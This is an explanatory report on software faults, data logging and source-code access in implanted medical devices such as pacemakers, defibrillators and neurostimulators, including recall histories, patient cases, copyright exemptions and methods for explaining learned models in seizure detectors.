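Boston Scientific told clinics on 18 August 2025 that new software was available to prevent pacemakers from entering Safety Mode outside the clinic. The update, Brady SMR5, made the pacemaker test its battery every day by using the radio for a few thousandths of a second and checking how the battery responded. If the battery's resistance was elevated, the device issued an alert. If the resistance continued to rise, the device switched off its long-range radio before the voltage drops could cause repeated resets. A clinician could still read the pacemaker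 by holding a wand over the patient's chest, but remote monitoring would stop.

The FDA's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) records that on 5 September, 18 days after the first letter, the company sent another describing two unintended behaviours. One was that the update did not switch the radio off completely. It blocked full communication sessions but not the brief automatic wake-ups that the pacemaker uses to begin remote monitoring. The wake-ups use less power than full sessions, but if the battery's resistance kept rising, they could still cause the resets that the update was meant to prevent.

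The other could occur if a magnet was near the device during the daily test. The software could misread the result and switch off the radio even though the battery was healthy. The monitoring system might then display an impossible expiry date for the battery, such as 1 January 2000. This could not happen in a pacemaker whose magnet response was turned off.

The incomplete shutdown left part of the original risk in place, while the magnet fault created a new problem by cutting off remote monitoring in patients whose batteries were fine. Neither fault directly affected sensing or pacing. Boston Scientific continued to recommend the update because it judged the benefits greater than the risks of replacing pacemakers as a precaution. This seems reasonable, since the update still blocked the sessions that had caused most cases of Safety Mode.

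In March 2026 the company released Brady SMR6, which corrected both faults. The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* adds that the release fixed a third, which could have frozen the device's reported battery status. The recall now covered more than 1.4 million devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again*.

Some problems remained after the August update. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) warns that reading the device with a wand in the clinic can still trigger Safety Mode. The warning applies to certain models with three years or less of battery life, in patients who depend on pacing and do not have remote monitoring. The letter also gives a 7.6% chance that one of these models will need early replacement because the battery test has switched off its radio. Affected devices are expected to lose about 11% of their battery life.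 These estimates come from more than 123,000 devices, but the company had followed them for at most three months after the update, a short time for implants that should last about a decade. The FDA notes that the battery alert may be too sensitive, which could lead surgeons to remove pacemakers earlier than necessary. Boston Scientific is developing another update to improve the test.

With SMR6, clinics also no longer receive an alert when a device's radio shuts down because of high resistance. Instead, the patient appears after 14 days on a list of people the system is not monitoring, so staff have to check that list and find out why the device has stopped transmitting.

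By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue as a whole. These totals include events from before the August update, so they do not measure the harm its faults caused. The FDA's notice about the first recall had listed two deaths and 832 injuries. The increase could reflect more failures, more complete reporting or both.

### A patient the design did not allow for

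The lawyer Karen Sandler has a heart condition that puts her at risk of sudden death. She received a defibrillator as a precaution, [after makers had refused to show her its source code](#). When she was pregnant, it shocked her repeatedly and needlessly. In Free Software Foundation Europe's *Why we need Free Software on medical devices with Karen Sandler*, a podcast interview, she says the device had classed palpitations as a dangerous rhythm, and that palpitations affect between a quarter and a third of pregnant women.

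Sandler says she could stop the shocks only by taking drugs that slowed her heart so much she struggled to climb a flight of stairs. She stopped taking them after the pregnancy. In TheArticle's *What happens when software becomes a matter of life and death?*, she says few people were in her situation, "so the manufacturer hadn't considered it". By her figures, only 15% of defibrillators go to people under 65, and fewer than half of patients are women.

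Poor performance in a small group like this can have little effect on a device's average results. Suppose a defibrillator gives inappropriate treatment to 5% of patients who are not pregnant and 50% of those who are. If 2 patients in every 1,000 are pregnant, the overall rate is 0.998 × 5% + 0.002 × 50% = 5.09%. A trial of ordinary size could not distinguish this from 5%, and it would include too few pregnant patients to study separately.

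Sandler's first-hand account is not enough to establish exactly why the device acted. The stored electrograms and the settings would show whether her heart rate had crossed a limit above which the discriminators do not operate or whether the discriminators had failed. The remedy depends on which of these happened. A clinician could raise a rate limit, as in the MADIT-RIT trial, though this might leave a dangerous rhythm untreated in a patient at risk of sudden death. A discriminator that misclassified the palpitations might need a change that only the maker could make. Either could happen without a programming error, since the device may have applied its rule correctly to a heart unlike those its designers had in mind.

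### Pulses on the screen that never reached the heart

Clinicians usually investigate a pacemaker by reading it with an external device called a programmer, so they depend on the pacemaker to report its own behaviour accurately. *An Unusual Case of Upper Rate Behaviour* (Müggler, Mutter and Müller-Burri, 2016) describes a pacemaker that reported its behaviour inaccurately. A 67-year-old patient came to hospital in Switzerland with sudden breathlessness during exertion. They had received a St Jude Medical dual-chamber pacemaker six years earlier because signals from the atrium were not reaching the ventricle reliably.

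In an exercise test, a patient's heart rate climbed to 135 beats a minute. The ventricle then suddenly began to respond to only every second atrial beat, which would halve its rate to about 67. The device's settings did not explain this, although it looks like the effect of a long refractory period. The programmed upper rate was 160, and the atrioventricular delay and refractory period together lasted 340 milliseconds, which should have let the device follow the atrium up to 176.

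The clinicians next checked whether the pulses were too weak. They raised the output to its maximum of 7.5 volts, but above 140 beats a minute some pulses still failed to produce a heartbeat. They then delivered pulses of the same strength through a separate test function of the pacemaker, and the heart responded to every one, even at 200 beats a minute. The lead and the heart muscle were therefore working, and something in the device was stopping some pulses during ordinary pacing.

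A safety limit that the clinicians could not see caused the pacemaker to block every second pulse. The limit, called runaway protection, prevents a faulty pacemaker from driving the heart dangerously fast by blocking pulses above a set rate. In these models it starts at 132.3 beats a minute, and the factory typically raises it to about 190, but random memory corruption had returned it to 132.3. At 135 beats a minute, pulses were due 444 milliseconds apart, which was less than the 454 milliseconds the limit required.

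The pacemaker continued to display a marker for each pulse, including the ones it had blocked. An electrocardiogram from electrodes on the skin revealed the fault because it recorded the heart's response independently of the pacemaker. The pacemaker also did not display the value of the limit, which the maker's staff could reach only through a password-protected engineering screen on the programmer. With their help, the clinicians reset the software and the pacemaker worked normally again. Müggler and colleagues note that the maker knew of only five such cases. Others may have gone unrecognised because the device's display would have suggested that it was pacing correctly.

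*Unpatchable*, a 2015 conference talk by Moe and Leverett, describes what it is like to rely on such a device. Marie Moe, a security researcher whose heart depends entirely on a pacemaker, learned only from a technical manual that it had a second wireless connection. The connection was switched off in her settings, but nobody had mentioned it to her. She said she worried less about someone attacking the pacemaker than about software bugs. The Swiss case gives some support to that ranking, since the patient's pacemaker failed during exercise without any attacker.

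### What a code review could have found

Some of these faults were visible in the rules, while others depended on facts about batteries, circuits or patients that no firmware contains. Makers have not published the code for these devices, so the middle column of the table is partly a judgement based on how each fault worked.

| Case | What the firmware could reveal | What required other evidence |
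|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker-mediated tachycardia | The loop, if the reader knows that beats can travel back to the atrium | How many patients have such a pathway, and how fast it conducts |
| Medtronic pauses | Probably nothing, since the fault was in a circuit | Tests of the circuit, or pauses in patients |
| ACCOLADE Safety Mode | The three-reset rule and the unsuitable fixed settings | That batteries would develop high resistance |
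| Wake-ups left on by the August update | Probably the missing step that should have stopped them | Whether a failing battery could still power them |
| Magnet error in the August update | Perhaps the lack of a check for a magnet | How a magnet changes the measurement |
| Sandler's shocks | The rate limits and discriminators | How her heart would beat during pregnancy |
| Blocked pulses in the Swiss patient | The hidden limit, and markers that appear even when it blocks a pulse | That the value in this patient's device had changed |

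A reviewer is most likely to find faults caused by two rules interacting, such as the wake-ups that stayed on after the rest of the radio had shut down. In the Swiss patient's case, a reviewer who read the maker's code without a copy of the device's memory would have reached the wrong answer, because the code would have shown that the limit existed and the factory records put it at about 190.

Testing can sometimes reveal a fault before patients receive the device. At Medtronic's estimated rate, 100 affected pacemakers running for a month would have had a 94% chance of producing at least one long pause (1 − 0.972<sup>100</sup>). A laboratory test of that size might have exposed the fault before the first sale, but only if the simulated heartbeats were irregular enough to produce the rare combination of events, and if separate equipment recorded the pulses, since the pacemakers' own logs would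 not have shown the fault.

In the case of its August update, Boston Scientific identified the wake-up and magnet faults only after clinics had begun to install the software, but it found the frozen battery status through an internal investigation before anyone had reported a case in a patient.

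## What a device records, and who may read its data and code

Anyone investigating a needless shock has to know what the device sensed and did at the time, and they cannot learn this from the firmware alone. Implants often keep only a small part of this information, and patients may be unable to read even that.

### Why an implant cannot keep everything

RNS samples four channels of brain activity 250 times a second, or 86.4 million values a day. Sisterson and colleagues found that their patients' model could hold only about four 90-second recordings, or about six minutes of activity. Storing a full day would take about 240 times as much memory.

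More memory would not be enough, because the implant also needs power to send the data out. In the ACCOLADE pacemakers, the radio alone could pull a weak battery below its minimum voltage. To upload data from RNS, someone holds a wand against the scalp over the implant, and an extended recording would require holding it there the whole time. When the wand is not in place, new recordings gradually replace any that the patient has not yet uploaded.

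### What a decision record would hold

To check a single decision, an investigator would need six items.

| Item | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Input signal | Whether the device sensed a heartbeat, a seizure or electrical noise |
| Settings in force | Whether, for example, a rate limit had taken the discriminators out of use |
| Firmware version | Which rules the device was running, and whether it had received an update |
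| Rule triggered | Which test or threshold led to the action |
| Action | Whether a pulse left the device, and how strong it was |
| Time | Whether the action coincided with a faint, a fall or a seizure |

For a learned model, the record would also have to identify the exact weights in use.

Most of these items take up little space. Settings and firmware change rarely, so each record could point to a stored copy. Suppose everything except the input signal fits into 32 bytes. Sisterson and colleagues' patients had about 950 detected events a day, so their records would take up about 30 kilobytes a day. A single 90-second RNS recording contains 90,000 values, or 90 kilobytes at one byte each. An implant could keep three days of short records in the space of one recording. The input signal takes up by far the most space, and an investigator cannot reconstruct it from the other items.

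The record of the action should come from a measurement of the output, not just from the command to deliver it, because a device can display markers for pulses it has blocked, as the Swiss patient's pacemaker did. A device also cannot be relied on to log its own failure, since the Medtronic pacemakers that paused left no record of the pauses.

### An audit of the RNS logs

Sisterson and colleagues checked how much data RNS preserves. They collected 14,394 recordings from their 12 patients, who had the implant for a combined 198.9 months. Even if every recording lasted the full 90 seconds, they would cover only 15 of about 6,050 days, or 0.25% of the time.

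The audit took considerable work. NeuroPace sent the raw recordings on an encrypted drive every three months, and the researchers wrote their own software to extract the other data from the web pages that clinicians use. They then compared four kinds of log for each programming period, the time between two changes of settings.

| Log | Contents | Limit | Share of events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
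| Stored recordings | Brain signal, detected patterns and therapies | About four at a time | Mean 3.0%, median 0.6% |
| Event list | Start time, patterns and therapies for each event | About 700 events between uploads | Mean 72.9%, median 80.0% |
| Neurostimulator history | Daily counts for up to 10 years, hourly counts for 180 days | 255 events an hour | Mean 84.9%, median 100% |
| Activity log | Total counts since the last upload | Unlikely to lose data | Used as the reference |

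More detailed logs were less complete. In a typical period, the device stored a recording of the brain signal for about one event in 170. The mean share of events with stored recordings is much higher than the median because in a few periods the device kept recordings of an unusually large share, up to 39.8%.

The event list often filled up before the next upload. Patients typically uploaded once a day, but at the average rate of 39.5 events an hour, the list reaches its limit of 700 events in less than 18 hours. The device then stops adding events to the list, but it continues to save new recordings by overwriting the oldest ones. At the end of a day with many events, it may therefore hold recordings of events that are missing from the list.

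Sisterson and colleagues also found errors in the clinic's database. It sometimes left out a magnet swipe, which patients use to mark a seizure, even though the device had recorded it. Changes to the settings could be missing if nobody had uploaded them properly from the programming laptop. An auditor might then judge a decision against settings the device was no longer using.

### How the missing recordings mislead

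The recordings that survive in RNS are a small, non-random sample of the patient's brain activity. The device keeps the latest ones, so a patient who uploads every morning will mostly preserve activity from the night. Physicians also reserve storage for particular triggers, such as magnet swipes or long episodes. NeuroPace researchers estimate in *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures* that 30% to 40% of long episodes are seizures, compared with fewer than 5% of scheduled recordings. A detector's apparent performance therefore depends partly on which kinds of recordings the device kept.

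To correct for this, a neurophysiologist on Sisterson's team reviewed every recording for probable seizures. The team calculated how well the detector performed for each pattern, separately for ordinary and long episodes, then weighted the results by how often each kind of event appeared in the summary counts.

In a hypothetical example, a device has stored 40 long episodes, of which the detector classified 36 correctly, and 10 short ones, of which it classified 5 correctly. The detector's accuracy on the stored recordings is 41 ÷ 50, or 82%. But if 95% of all episodes in the summary counts were short, its accuracy weighted by those counts is only 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 50% = 52%.

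The same kind of correction changed the averages for the real patients considerably.

| Measure | Stored recordings alone | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 85.1% |
| Sensitivity | 51.5% | 68.1% |
| Specificity | 93.2% | 84.6% |

A clinician who looked only at the stored recordings would have concluded that the detectors missed about half of probable seizures and seldom responded to other activity. Reweighting the recordings raised the estimated share of probable seizures detected to about two thirds, and more than doubled the estimated share of other activity that triggered the detectors. The uncorrected figures could therefore lead a clinician to make a detector more sensitive when it was already firing too readily. The error had no simple correction because its size and direction varied unpredictably between programming periods.

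Reweighting cannot account for seizures that left no recording. If the detector misses a seizure, the device saves a recording of it only if one was scheduled at that time or someone swipes a magnet, which most patients in the study rarely did. The true sensitivity may therefore be lower than 68.1%. The results also depend on one reviewer's judgement, whereas three experts in the NeuroPace study all agreed on only 83.2% of the channels they reviewed. The weights in the published formulas also do not generally add up to 1, as they should in a weighted average. The researchers' software presumably corrects for this, and others can check because the scripts are public.

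Scheduled recordings do not depend on the detector, so they should give a fairer picture, but RNS often gives them low priority and overwrites them. Ojemann, Scheid and colleagues studied 20 patients whose detections rose and fell in cycles of 7 to 49 days in *Resting-state background features demonstrate multidien cycles in long-term EEG device recordings* (2023). There were fewer scheduled recordings without stimulation at the peak of the cycle than at its low point. An auditor who used them as a baseline would therefore have too few recordings from the days when the brain was most active.

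The second-generation RNS stores about 12 minutes, twice as much as the first, but Sisterson and colleagues expect the same biases. By 2023, NeuroPace had collected more than 10 million recordings from over 4,500 patients. If each lasted 90 seconds, that would average about 55 hours per patient. That is enough data to train a seizure classifier, but it may not include a recording from the particular afternoon a physician wants to examine.

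### Ten-minute averages in adaptive DBS

Medtronic's Percept stimulator stores a continuous history, but in much less detail. Outside the clinic, it saves the brain signal as ten-minute averages for up to 60 days, according to Stanslaski and colleagues. In single-threshold mode, the device calculates beta power every 100 milliseconds and can move the current from one limit to the other in 250 milliseconds. Each stored average therefore covers 6,000 calculations. The device waits before and after each change in current, but the current could still change several hundred times in ten minutes.

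An average can obscure a brief but important event. Suppose the threshold is 250 and the signal stays at 200 for ten minutes. The current remains at its lower limit. If the signal is instead at 150 for nine minutes and at 650 for one, the current rises to its upper limit for about a minute. The stored average is 200 in both cases. If the patient fell during that minute, a clinician who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect that stimulation had increased.

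The averages suit the dual-threshold mode better because the current changes over minutes, but a full rise takes two and a half minutes and can still begin and end within one average. Patients can fill some of the gaps by triggering a 30-second recording when they notice a problem such as dyskinesia. The recording shows the clinician the signal in detail from that point on, but not what led up to the problem. In the clinic, the device can also stream the signal live, as it did for the team in Berlin.

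### A patient's request for his own data

Hugo Campos received a Medtronic defibrillator in November 2007. He wanted to know how well it was working and what it was detecting in his heart, WKNO (2012) reported. According to MedCity News' *Patient’s demand for his device data leads Medtronic to uncharted territory*, he asked for the raw data rather than the reports his doctor received. Medtronic repeatedly referred him to his doctor. Campos suspected a commercial reason, since makers depend on doctors to sell their products. The company later agreed to meet him at its headquarters and said it was willing to provide the data, though its spokesman asked how to make it meaningful to patients.

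Campos still has no dependable access to his implant's data. The Coalition of Medical Device Patients and Researchers' *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), which he joined, describes more than 70 emails since 2014 and repeated contacts with clinic staff. He has opted out of remote monitoring on his current defibrillator because it would not give him direct access to the data. Without remote monitoring, his doctor may not be alerted to a serious problem between visits.

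Few people in the field openly oppose access. KevinMD's *Keeping up with the rapid developments in mobile health technology* (2018) reports that the makers its writer met all thought patients should have the same data as doctors. It was less clear whether "device data" included the algorithm that detects abnormal rhythms. According to Medtech Insight's *Patients Have Rights To Their Own Device-Generated Data, FDA Clarifies*, FDA guidance also calls on makers and physicians to share a patient's recorded data on request. Such guidance is not binding, however, and Campos's experience suggests that agreement in principle has not given patients a reliable way to get access.

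The coalition's petition gives two other examples. Kayvan Zahiri uses a home ventilator that records air pressures, volumes, every alarm and every settings change. This is close to a full decision record, but patients cannot obtain it. Karen Sandler's current defibrillator comes from a company with a shrinking presence in the United States. The main hospitals in her city do not have a programmer for it, so she depends on the company's only local representative to read the device and change its settings.

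Other people may get a device's data more easily than the patient can. Rowe (2023) describes the case of Mr. Compton, who escaped a fire at his home. Prosecutors used data from his pacemaker to charge him with arson and insurance fraud, and a judge refused to exclude the data.

### The argument for publishing source code

Before Sandler received her first defibrillator in 2008, she asked Medtronic, St. Jude Medical and Boston Scientific to let her read their code, and offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Outline's *Why can’t Karen Sandler get the source code for her pacemaker?* reports that one employee told her "there was no way it was going to happen". She also filed an unsuccessful request under the Freedom of Information Act, according to MassDevice's *Medical device security*.

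Sandler, Ohrstrom and colleagues at the Software Freedom Law Center, which provides legal services to open-source developers, turned this request into a policy proposal in *Killed by Code* (2010). Programmers make about one error per 100 lines, they argue, so a program of a million lines will still contain about 1,000 errors after most have been fixed. In their account, the FDA was unlikely to examine an implant's software unless the device had repeatedly failed or its maker had recalled it. A 2008 Supreme Court ruling, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, had also stopped patients from suing in state courts over defects in devices approved through the FDA's strictest process. Patients therefore had to trust the maker. Sandler and colleagues wanted the FDA to make companies publish the code of life-critical implants, or at least to keep a copy itself in case a company went bankrupt.

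Sandler and colleagues cite a comparison by the security firm Veracode, in which open-source teams fixed security flaws in an average of 36 days and commercial suppliers took 82. The open-source programs had almost as many flaws to begin with, which suggests that publishing code speeds up repairs more than it prevents errors. The gain in speed might be smaller for implants, because the maker would also have to test each repair and get it to patients through clinics. Sandler and colleagues also cite a study of medical device recalls between 1983 and 1997, which found that basic testing would have caught 98% of the software failures. This finding supports requiring better tests at least as much as it supports publishing code.

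In their most serious case, a 21-year-old man died in 2005 after his Guidant defibrillator short-circuited. Guidant had known of the fault since 2002 and had corrected it in new devices, but kept selling the older ones without warning doctors. Doctors needed the company's 25 failure reports, because reading the source code would not have revealed the fault.

### The case for secrecy

Medtronic gave its reasons in a statement that MassDevice published. The company said that the FDA already reviews the software, and that the code is so specialised that a patient would be unlikely to find it useful. It also said that disclosure would expose the design of its hardware, which competitors could copy.

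The commercial concern is reasonable, but it does not explain why makers rejected a non-disclosure agreement, which would have given them a legal remedy if Sandler had shared the code. The claim that patients would not find the code useful is also weak. Few patients could review firmware themselves, but patients could benefit if independent engineers reviewed it.

A stronger argument against publishing code is that attackers could read it too. Sandler and colleagues reply that secrecy mainly hinders the people who would fix the flaws. They cite a 2008 study in which researchers without the source code worked out part of a defibrillator's radio protocol. The researchers could then read private data, change the settings and make the device deliver shocks. Medtronic's statement also weakens the argument, because the company said its security methods were already public and standard.

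Even so, implants can take longer to fix than the software in most of these comparisons. A company can install a fix on its own computers within hours of learning about a flaw, while a patient may have to wait for a clinic appointment. During that time, anyone who had found the flaw in the published code could exploit it. Makers could reduce this risk by letting independent reviewers examine the code and repairing the flaws they find before publishing it.

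Without such a review, patients have to trust a maker's assurances. When Sandler needed a replacement, she asked companies for a defibrillator whose radio she could switch off. In *Cyborg Lawyer 2.0, "Hack Proof"* (2017), Sandler recalls a representative of Biotronik, another maker, telling her its devices were "hack proof", a claim she had no way to check.

### What US copyright law allows

Patients and researchers who cannot get data or code from a maker may try to extract it from the device. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and three are relevant to implants.

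| Exemption | What it covers | Outlook after October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Access to personal data from a medical device or its monitoring system | Copyright Office intends to recommend renewal |
| Security research | Good-faith research on the security of computer programs | Copyright Office intends to recommend renewal |
| Repair | Programs and data files, for diagnosing, maintaining or repairing a medical device | Under full review |

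The patient-data exemption dates from 2015 and at first covered only devices wholly or partly inside the body (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). In 2021 the Librarian of Congress loosened it and added the repair exemption, which, according to DOTmed, covers error logs and configuration files. These logs and files could supply several items of a decision record.

Repair is the most contested of the three. Two industry groups challenged the exemption in court, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that using the software for repairs is fair use, as Weld reported in *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* (2026). Eight weeks later, on 28 October, the Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing every current exemption except this one. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), opponents had raised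 meaningful objections, so supporters must submit new evidence. The final round of comments closes in March 2027.

An exemption removes one legal risk but does not oblige a maker to hand over anything. A patient would still have to get past the security of a device that may be keeping them alive, or find someone who could. The coalition argues in its petition that artificial intelligence makes this more realistic, because patients can increasingly build their own tools to read and interpret the data.

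Exemptions are also of little use if the software runs on a company's servers. In 2024, the head of the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research into harmful outputs from online AI systems. She found that the obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms, not the ban on breaking locks (Federal Register, 2024). The same problem would arise with a brain-computer interface whose decoder ran on the maker's servers, since the user would have no copy to unlock.

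### Open code in insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes have already tried open code in a closed-loop device, though one worn on the body rather than fully implanted. A sensor measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin is needed, and a pump delivers it. Patients and their families began publishing such an algorithm in 2015 through a project called OpenAPS.

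Users can read the rule and check its arithmetic. In its simplest form, the algorithm predicts where glucose will settle by taking the current level and subtracting the expected effect of insulin still active in the body. Suppose glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre, 2 units of insulin are still active, and each unit lowers glucose by 40. The prediction is 200 − 2 × 40 = 120. With a target of 100, the user needs another (120 − 100) ÷ 40 = 0.5 units. The full version also accounts for meals and recent trends, and limits how much insulin it can deliver. For each decision, the software logs the figures it used and a short reason, so a user can see why the dose changed.

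The main randomised trial of such a system, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside and colleagues, 2022), included 97 children and adults. Over 24 weeks, the share of time glucose spent in the target range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source algorithm. In the comparison group, whose pumps did not adjust the dose automatically, it fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or over three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar.

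The trial is good evidence that patients can develop an effective medical algorithm in public, but it cannot show that openness made the algorithm better, because the comparison group had no automation. The approach would be harder to copy in an implant, because an insulin user can disconnect the pump and can run the algorithm on a phone, which has plenty of memory and a battery the user charges every day.

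### What source code leaves out

Published code is useful to an auditor only if it matches the code in the device. To check this, an independent engineer would have to build the firmware from the published source and compare it with a copy read from the implant. Even a match would not reveal a corrupted setting like the one in the Swiss patient's pacemaker.

The source code of a learned model may specify almost none of its behaviour. The code for the three-electrode cursor decoder described earlier would just multiply each spike count by a weight and add the results. The same code with different weights could move the cursor in the opposite direction. An auditor would therefore also need the weights, and the training data to find out where they came from. Even with all of these, the auditor might be unable to explain a particular output from a large neural network.

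Code also cannot show what a patient's body was doing. Besides the shocks during her pregnancy, Sandler received one while exercising at a gym. She writes that someone had set the device to be too sensitive, so it measured her heart rate as double the actual rate. A reader of the source code could have learned that the device might double-count heartbeats, but not that it had done so in her case.

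## Methods for explaining a learned model's output

A large neural network is too complex to follow step by step, so researchers have developed separate methods for explaining a model after it has been trained, known as post hoc explanations. Most of these methods estimate which parts of the input influenced the output. Engineers can also choose a model simple enough to understand directly, or attach a confidence score to each output so that the device does not act on outputs that are likely to be wrong.

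### Dividing an output among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The simplest version, occlusion, masks one input, such as a channel of brain activity, and measures how far the output falls. Shapley values, which come from game theory, extend this idea to every combination of inputs. For input *i*:

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)]

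Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of that set, and *f* is the model's output when only the inputs in brackets are present. The formula gives the average change in output when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

Suppose a seizure detector uses two features, A and B. It gives a seizure probability of 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

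| Order | Change from adding A | Change from adding B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A alone adds 0.4 and B alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. Someone who sees only 0.5 and 0.3 cannot tell that the features reinforce each other.

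Shapley values also describe the model, not the brain. Suppose feature A is electrical noise from the jaw muscles, which this patient tenses during seizures. A still gets a value of 0.5 because the detector relies on it, even though tensing the jaw did not cause the seizure. Relaxing the jaw would lower the detector's output without stopping the seizure, which the device might then miss.

A channel always contains some signal, so to treat it as absent, the method has to replace that signal with zeros, an average or random noise, and this choice can also change the result.

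### When two channels carry the same signal

Neighbouring electrodes often record nearly the same activity. Suppose A and B are now two such channels that always rise and fall together. The table compares three hypothetical detectors.

| Detector | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley values (A, B) | Drop when masked (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A and ignores B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 |
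| Averages A and B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Responds fully to either | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

In real recordings the two channels are either both active or both quiet, so all three detectors make the same decisions. As with the cursor decoder's weights, chance can determine which detector training produces, so retraining could move all the credit from A to B without changing any decision. For the third detector, occlusion gives both channels zero credit, even though they alone drive the output.

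Each channel can also mix several sources. In electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity from the scalp, one channel may contain seizure activity, muscle noise and electrical interference. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) describes a method that separates a recording into independent components, then attributes a seizure detector's output to them. This is more useful to an engineer who suspects that the detector responds to muscle noise, but its usefulness depends on how cleanly the components separate.

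### Gradient maps and counterfactuals

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. A computer can calculate the gradients for all inputs in one pass back through the network, which is much faster than testing combinations. Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, applies gradients to the network's feature maps, which record where in the input the network has detected a particular pattern:

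*L* = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>*A*<sup>k</sup>)

*A*<sup>k</sup> is the *k*th feature map, α<sub>k</sub> is the average gradient for that map, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one map has a weight of 0.5 and the values 0, 2 and 4 at three successive moments, and another has a weight of −1 and the values 3, 1 and 0. The weighted sums are −3, 0 and 2, so Grad-CAM shows 0, 0 and 2. It correctly highlights the third moment, but it shows the same value for the first moment, which contained strong evidence against a seizure, as for the second, which was neutral.

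Such maps can look more convincing than they should. *Multimodal Pretraining for Generalizable EEG Representation Learning* (2026) presents a Grad-CAM map of one correctly detected seizure, in which the highlighted spikes match a known seizure pattern, and concludes that its model focuses on physiologically meaningful activity. A single example is weak evidence for this, especially since the spikes may be the most prominent feature of the recording.

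A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would have led to a different decision. If the two-feature detector stimulates at 0.6 or above, removing either A or B would have prevented stimulation. Both features were therefore necessary, which is hard to see from their Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.3.

In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, a report on an expert group convened by the MHRA, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) consider counterfactuals valuable because they show clinicians and patients which risk factors to change. This works for smoking, but patients cannot adjust one frequency band of their brain activity at will. The smallest mathematical change that would alter the model's output may also produce a signal that no brain could generate. Counterfactuals about device settings are more practical for implants.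 In the earlier defibrillator example, the device would have withheld the shock if the VF zone had begun at 200 beats a minute instead of 180.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model relies on. In a deletion test, researchers mask the inputs in order of their supposed importance. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall faster than when they mask inputs at random. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the most important parts first. *Cortical-SSM* (2025) used both tests on a decoder of imagined movements, with 100 recordings from each of two datasets, and its explanations beat random order every time. Beating random order is a weak test, because a ranking can do so and still leave out much of what the model relies on.

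In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) tested six explanation methods on five EEG foundation models, large networks trained on many unlabelled recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. They masked each channel separately and compared the resulting drop in output with each method's ranking of the channels. The table gives rank correlations for some of the methods and models on normal recordings. A value of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they tend to be reversed. Integrated gradients, in the second row, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

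| Method | CBraMod | EEGMamba | BIOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.59 | 0.99 | −0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.59 | −0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.69 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Grad-CAM performed worst overall, probably because these networks lack the image-like layout it was designed for, but it was the best of the four for BIOT. Engineers therefore have to test a method on the model they want to explain rather than rely on its reputation.

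The methods were generally less reliable at identifying which moments mattered. When Ma and Wang divided recordings into five segments for EEGMamba, Shapley values ranked the segments perfectly (1.0), while occlusion tended to reverse the order (−0.4). This is a serious weakness for closed-loop devices, because investigators often need to know what triggered a particular pulse. The tests also covered only correct outputs with a probability of at least 0.7, whereas investigators mostly need to explain errors.

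Another check is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the model learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that guided backpropagation, a way of drawing gradient maps, fails this test. According to the paper, such checks are necessary but not sufficient.

*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) measures the reliability of explanations for a network that removes noise from EEG. On one dataset, explanations scored 0.62 for the trained network and 0.64 for an untrained copy. The paper explains that the score measures how well an explanation matches the network's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is useful. The model itself therefore still needs testing, even when its explanations are faithful.

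### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study a network's internal activity directly. This helps to separate the information a network contains from the information it uses.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested three models on five tasks, including seizure detection, for 63 features that specialists already measure, such as the power in a frequency band. In 89.6% of the 945 combinations of model, task and feature, a simple linear formula could recover the feature from the model's internal activity. The researchers then erased the feature's traces from that activity and retested the model. Performance clearly fell in 68.6% of combinations. In another 21.1%, the model encoded the feature but was not shown to rely on it, so a list of what a model has encoded would overstate what drives its decisions.

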